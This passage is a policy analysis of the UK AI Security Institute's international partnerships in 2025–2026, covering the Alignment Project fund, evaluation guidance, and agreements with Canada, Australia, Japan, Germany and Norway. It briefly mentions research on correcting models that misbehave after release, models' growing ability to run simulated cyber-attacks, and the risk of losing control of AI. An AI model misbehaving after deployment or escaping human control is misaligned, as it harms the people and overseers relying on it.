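Canada's money went to the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. On 30 July the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR, about 3% of the C$29 million (£15.9 million) the fund then had. The fund's other early backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced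 Research and Invention Agency.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, far more than Canada did, and Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined. More than 800 applications had come from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. These went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

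Canada did not simply hand its million dollars to the British institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects at Canadian universities, each with C$165,000 for a year and access to computing and expert support:

- Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave.
- Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release.
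- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is generating artificial physics data, for which the right answers are known, to study how models learn.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is adapting statistical methods to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

The first year of all four comes to C$660,000. CIFAR may extend them for a second year, but the original C$1 million would cover only two extensions.

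Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, also won a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can follow. Bengio is on the fund's advisory board. AISI reports that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

The Alignment Project was AISI's idea, and most of its backers are companies, charities or British public bodies. But Canada's contribution is the best-documented result of the partnership between the two institutes, with a stated sum and named researchers. It may not lead to regular funding. In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, while promising other academic grants.

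### Guidance on evaluation, 2026

After its joint tests, the network turned to written guidance, and on 13 February 2026 it published eight points of agreement from its San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes fairly basic advice, such as describing methods fully enough for others to repeat them and checking the records for faults. It also recommends considering different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on how much detail to publish, or on whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

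The UK, as the network's coordinator, promised more detailed guidance later in the year and delivered it on time. The network completed the document in July, and Australia published it on the 24th. It builds on draft guidance from the US agency NIST.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem the three institutes met on the reading benchmark in 2024. It advises evaluators always to score answers the same way, but allows them to adapt their instructions to each model if they want to find the most it can do. For a comparison like the one in 2024, the institutes would then need to decide beforehand which kind of result they wanted. The guidance also tells evaluators to check an AI judge against human marking on a sample of answers, which the two later exercises had shown to be necessary.

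However, it covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, mainly tests of what models can do. It leaves out agents and tests of safeguards, the main subjects of the two exercises in 2025. The AI Security Institute says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

### The remaining pledges

It is harder to tell what became of several smaller promises from 2024 and 2025. Some of this work is confidential, so a lack of published results would not prove that the partners did nothing.

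The Canadian partnership provided for secondments between the two institutes, but it remains unclear whether any took place. Shahar Avin joined AISI on secondment to lead its systemic safety grants, but he came from a British research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

The promise to share computing power is similarly difficult to check. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing, and the four Canadian projects receive computing support. This differs from the 2024 pledge to let the Canadian institute use part of AISI's priority access to British supercomputers.

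The British and French governments had announced further workshops between AISI and INESIA. Both countries belong to the network, which held technical workshops in San Diego that December, but a meeting of the whole network would not count as one of the bilateral workshops they had announced.

Joint publications are easier to find. British, French and Singaporean staff all contributed to the papers on the multilingual and agent tests. But nine network members produced those papers together, and they are not the separate research by AISI with Inria or with the Singaporean institute that the bilateral announcements might suggest.

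## Agreements with Australia, Japan, Germany, Canada and Norway in 2026

Between late May and mid-November 2026, the UK agreed texts on AI safety with Australia, Japan, Germany and Norway, and renewed its partnership with Canada. The new round began soon after AISI tested one American model.

### The Mythos test and the "middle powers"

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April and found that it continued the improvement of earlier models on hacking puzzles and did significantly better on multi-step simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, became the second model to complete one of these attacks. Governments without access to Mythos now had good reason to worry about their own banks and power grids, and AISI was one of the few public bodies that could tell them about the model first-hand.

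Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters on 28 April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She planned to work with "middle powers", countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but without an AI industry as large as America's or China's. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) gives France, Germany and Canada as examples.

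Kendall (2026) set out her reasoning in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI the same day. Five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She argued that Britain could not do without their technology, but could gain leverage by making itself "an indispensable partner" to others. She wanted the government to back British AI companies and to work more closely with allies by investing together and improving their resilience, including on AI security.

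Kendall was much less specific about what allies would receive. Her one firm promise on AI security was guidance on evaluation, which the International Network was already due to publish in July. Of the existing partnerships she listed, she mentioned joint work on AI security only for the one with Canada. She also insisted that none of this would weaken the relationship with the United States.

### Australia

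On 25 May, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum in Canberra with Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology. Under it, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute are to share information on what frontier models can do, research emerging risks and develop good practice in testing.

The two governments presented the memorandum differently. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* emphasises cyber-attacks and how AI can strengthen defences against them. It also says the memorandum will "open the door to staff exchanges", wording that does not require any exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists joint research on ways to measure, test and manage risks, as well as support for the International Network,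 and presents cooperation as a way for Australia to build its own technical skills. It does not mention cyber-attacks or staff exchanges.

Australia, like Canada in 2024, was still setting up its institute when Charlton signed the agreement. But Australia was better prepared, because its staff had already run hacking tests with AISI in 2025 and its institute had joined the Alignment Project by February 2026. Even so, the UK probably provided most of the expertise at first.

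### Japan

The Japanese agreement is one paragraph in a much broader document, the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 14 June. The document builds on a 1994 science agreement and later partnerships on digital policy, semiconductors, economic security and cyber security. Most of the AI paragraph concerns industry, including chips, supply chains and the use of AI in science.

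Only one sentence covers the UK and Japanese safety institutes, and it says they will "deepen cooperation" on the science of evaluation through the International Network rather than bilaterally. The pledge is almost impossible to check because both institutes already took part in the network's tests and would presumably have continued without it. Working through the network does suit Japan's institute, though, which concentrates on coordination and guidance.

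The two governments also agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI, which is the main bilateral element. They did not specify who would attend or how often it would meet, and it will also cover chips and supply chains, leaving less time for safety. The UK also promised to support Japan as host of an AI summit after Switzerland's in 2027.

### Germany

Germany and the UK issued a joint statement on 30 June that deals only with AI safety and security. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reprinted it as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The statement names DSIT and AISI on the British side, and the digital ministry, the interior ministry and the German AI Safety and Security Institute on the German side.

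The two countries will share good practice in evaluation, including on what advanced AI means for cyber security, and contribute to the international evidence on AI. They will also "align research priorities" and exchange expertise through "novel collaboration" between their teams. Aligning priorities could help the two institutes avoid duplicating work. But the governments named no research topic apart from cyber security, and they did not explain what would be novel about the collaboration.

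Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, added the condition that cooperation must respect the powers of the EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. No other partner needed this condition. The German institute can test models and do research with AISI, but Germany cannot agree separate rules for those developers with the UK. The AI Office also takes part in the International Network's tests, so its work with AISI may overlap with the German institute's.

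### The break-up of DSIT

Three weeks after the German statement, the UK began closing DSIT, the British department named in it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after Keir Starmer resigned in June, divided DSIT's functions among other departments on 22 July. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office; science and innovation went to the business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; and online safety and telecoms went to the culture department.

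The main gain for foreign partners is that AISI is now closer to the prime minister, so they can expect their concerns to reach him more easily. Burnham also created an AI taskforce at the centre of government, with his own adviser. In November he drew publicly on an AISI briefing on the growing risks and asked the institute to publish it.

The disadvantage is that AISI and the national research budget are now in different departments, so a partner that wants both joint tests and joint research grants may have to negotiate with both. The government did not explain what would happen to agreements that name DSIT, such as those with Germany and Singapore. Since they are not binding, the Cabinet Office can presumably take over DSIT's part without signing anything new. The disruption was probably small, because AISI still does the technical work and Narayan remained AI minister.

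### The renewal with Canada

The Cabinet Office announced the renewed Canadian partnership on 13 October. The table compares it with the ministerial statement of May 2024.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Create "pathways" for sharing expertise | Hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; explore coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Enable exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
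| Computing | AISI shares its priority access to the AI Research Resource | Not mentioned |
| Protecting society | Plan a research programme on systemic safety with the US institute | Share lessons on building resilience at home |
| Standards | Exchange information; work with standards bodies | Develop interoperable standards; choose priorities for common international ones |
| Sensitive information | No specific arrangement | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
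| International reports on AI risk | Contribute jointly | Not mentioned |
| Further agreement | Work toward a memorandum | Not mentioned |

Standards have gone from a minor concern to a top priority. The Cabinet Office now describes joint work on standards that both countries could recognise, so that a developer that had proved its security practices were sound in one country would not have to do so again under different rules in the other.

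The use of Five Eyes channels is new. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in June 2026 its cyber security partnership called on organisations to act on the growing risk from AI. The alliance's members have long-established ways of exchanging secret reports, which could carry findings that may be too dangerous to send by ordinary means, such as how a model breaks into computer systems. Australia could use the same channels, but France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Singapore are outside the alliance. AISI may therefore share more with some partners than with others, although its agreements with developers could still limit what it passes on to anyone.

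The renewal also allows some inferences about the first two years. The institutes still have to "explore" coordinated evaluations, so they probably had not yet run one outside the International Network. The announcement does not mention the shared computing, which may have gone unused or which Canada may no longer have needed. This omission is weak evidence, though, because the announcement also leaves out the Alignment Project, which Canada helped fund.

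### Norway

Narayan and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed their joint statement in Oslo on 12 November. It extends a December 2024 strategic partnership to AI. The statement covers computing infrastructure, research policy and military AI as well as AI security. A British taskforce called RAID will look for joint military AI projects with Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI.

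AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice in security and testing and exchange knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced systems. They will work on cyber security through the two national cyber agencies, the NCSC and the NSM. This is sensible because those agencies can warn operators of power stations or hospitals about a danger AISI finds.

The arrangements with Norway already reflect the new division of responsibilities in London. The Cabinet Office published the statement and is in charge of AISI, but the business and science department coordinates the work. That makes sense for chips and research funding, but for AI safety, Norwegian officials have to go through one department to arrange cooperation with an institute that belongs to another.

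None of the five partners publicly announced that it had obtained a promise of access to unreleased models, a budget or a joint test on a named model. The clearest change since 2024 is the attention to cyber security, which is mentioned in the British account of the Australian memorandum and in the German and Norwegian statements.

### Dependence on American companies

AISI attracts these countries mainly because it has access to unreleased models. The White House's reason for interrupting that access in September was "Because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. That reason matters to these countries too, because it would apply to every future model.

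The companies can also decline to submit models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop other strengths, such as verification methods and ways to trace what AI agents do. They think it could be an "honest broker" on these subjects because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also advise it not to become a research funder, which is awkward for the partnerships because the best-documented Canadian contribution went into a fund that AISI runs.

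AISI would still have plenty of models to test without American cooperation. In July 2026 it reported that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Partners could study such models together without permission, so losing access to closed models would mainly mean learning about new capabilities later.

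But early warning matters. AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, so a six-month delay could leave governments at least one doubling behind. Both of these open models are also Chinese, so an ally that relied on them would depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work.

### What allies can do without the United States and China

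The doubts about Washington are also the main argument for working with allies. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, notes that the US had already temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It argues that a strategy based only on closeness to the US "looks less sensible with every passing day", and that AISI gives Britain international standing that money cannot buy. But it acknowledges that the leading models and most of the computing power are still in the United States. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) again urged the UK to advance cooperation among these allies.

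Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers fall back on American frameworks when they have not built a complementary one of their own. Its example is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined only after initial opposition from France, which also shows how hard it is for allies to agree.

Such cooperation has limits. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, Chatham House, December 2026) argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the US and China on board. This is hard to dispute, because companies in those two countries build nearly all the most capable models, and no agreement between the UK, Canada and Germany can make them stop training one. Allies can agree on how to test models, but testing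 does not restrain developers who are free to ignore the results.

That is still a reason to start with allies, provided they prepare something the larger powers could later adopt. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty frameworks and "red lines" in advance, so that governments can put them into effect quickly after an AI crisis. The standards work with Canada could contribute to this. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September to discuss AI safety.

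On 30 November, Burnham offered other countries AISI's "capabilities and expertise" and called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would require developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

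The offer to other countries could make the bilateral agreements less valuable, because governments without one may now get similar help from the same small team of specialists. As for the compact, the G20 includes the US and China as well as Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. There are slight signs that the US position is changing. President Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his AI taskforce said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That requirement is close to one of Burnham's proposals, but far short of an agreement with China on what developers may build.
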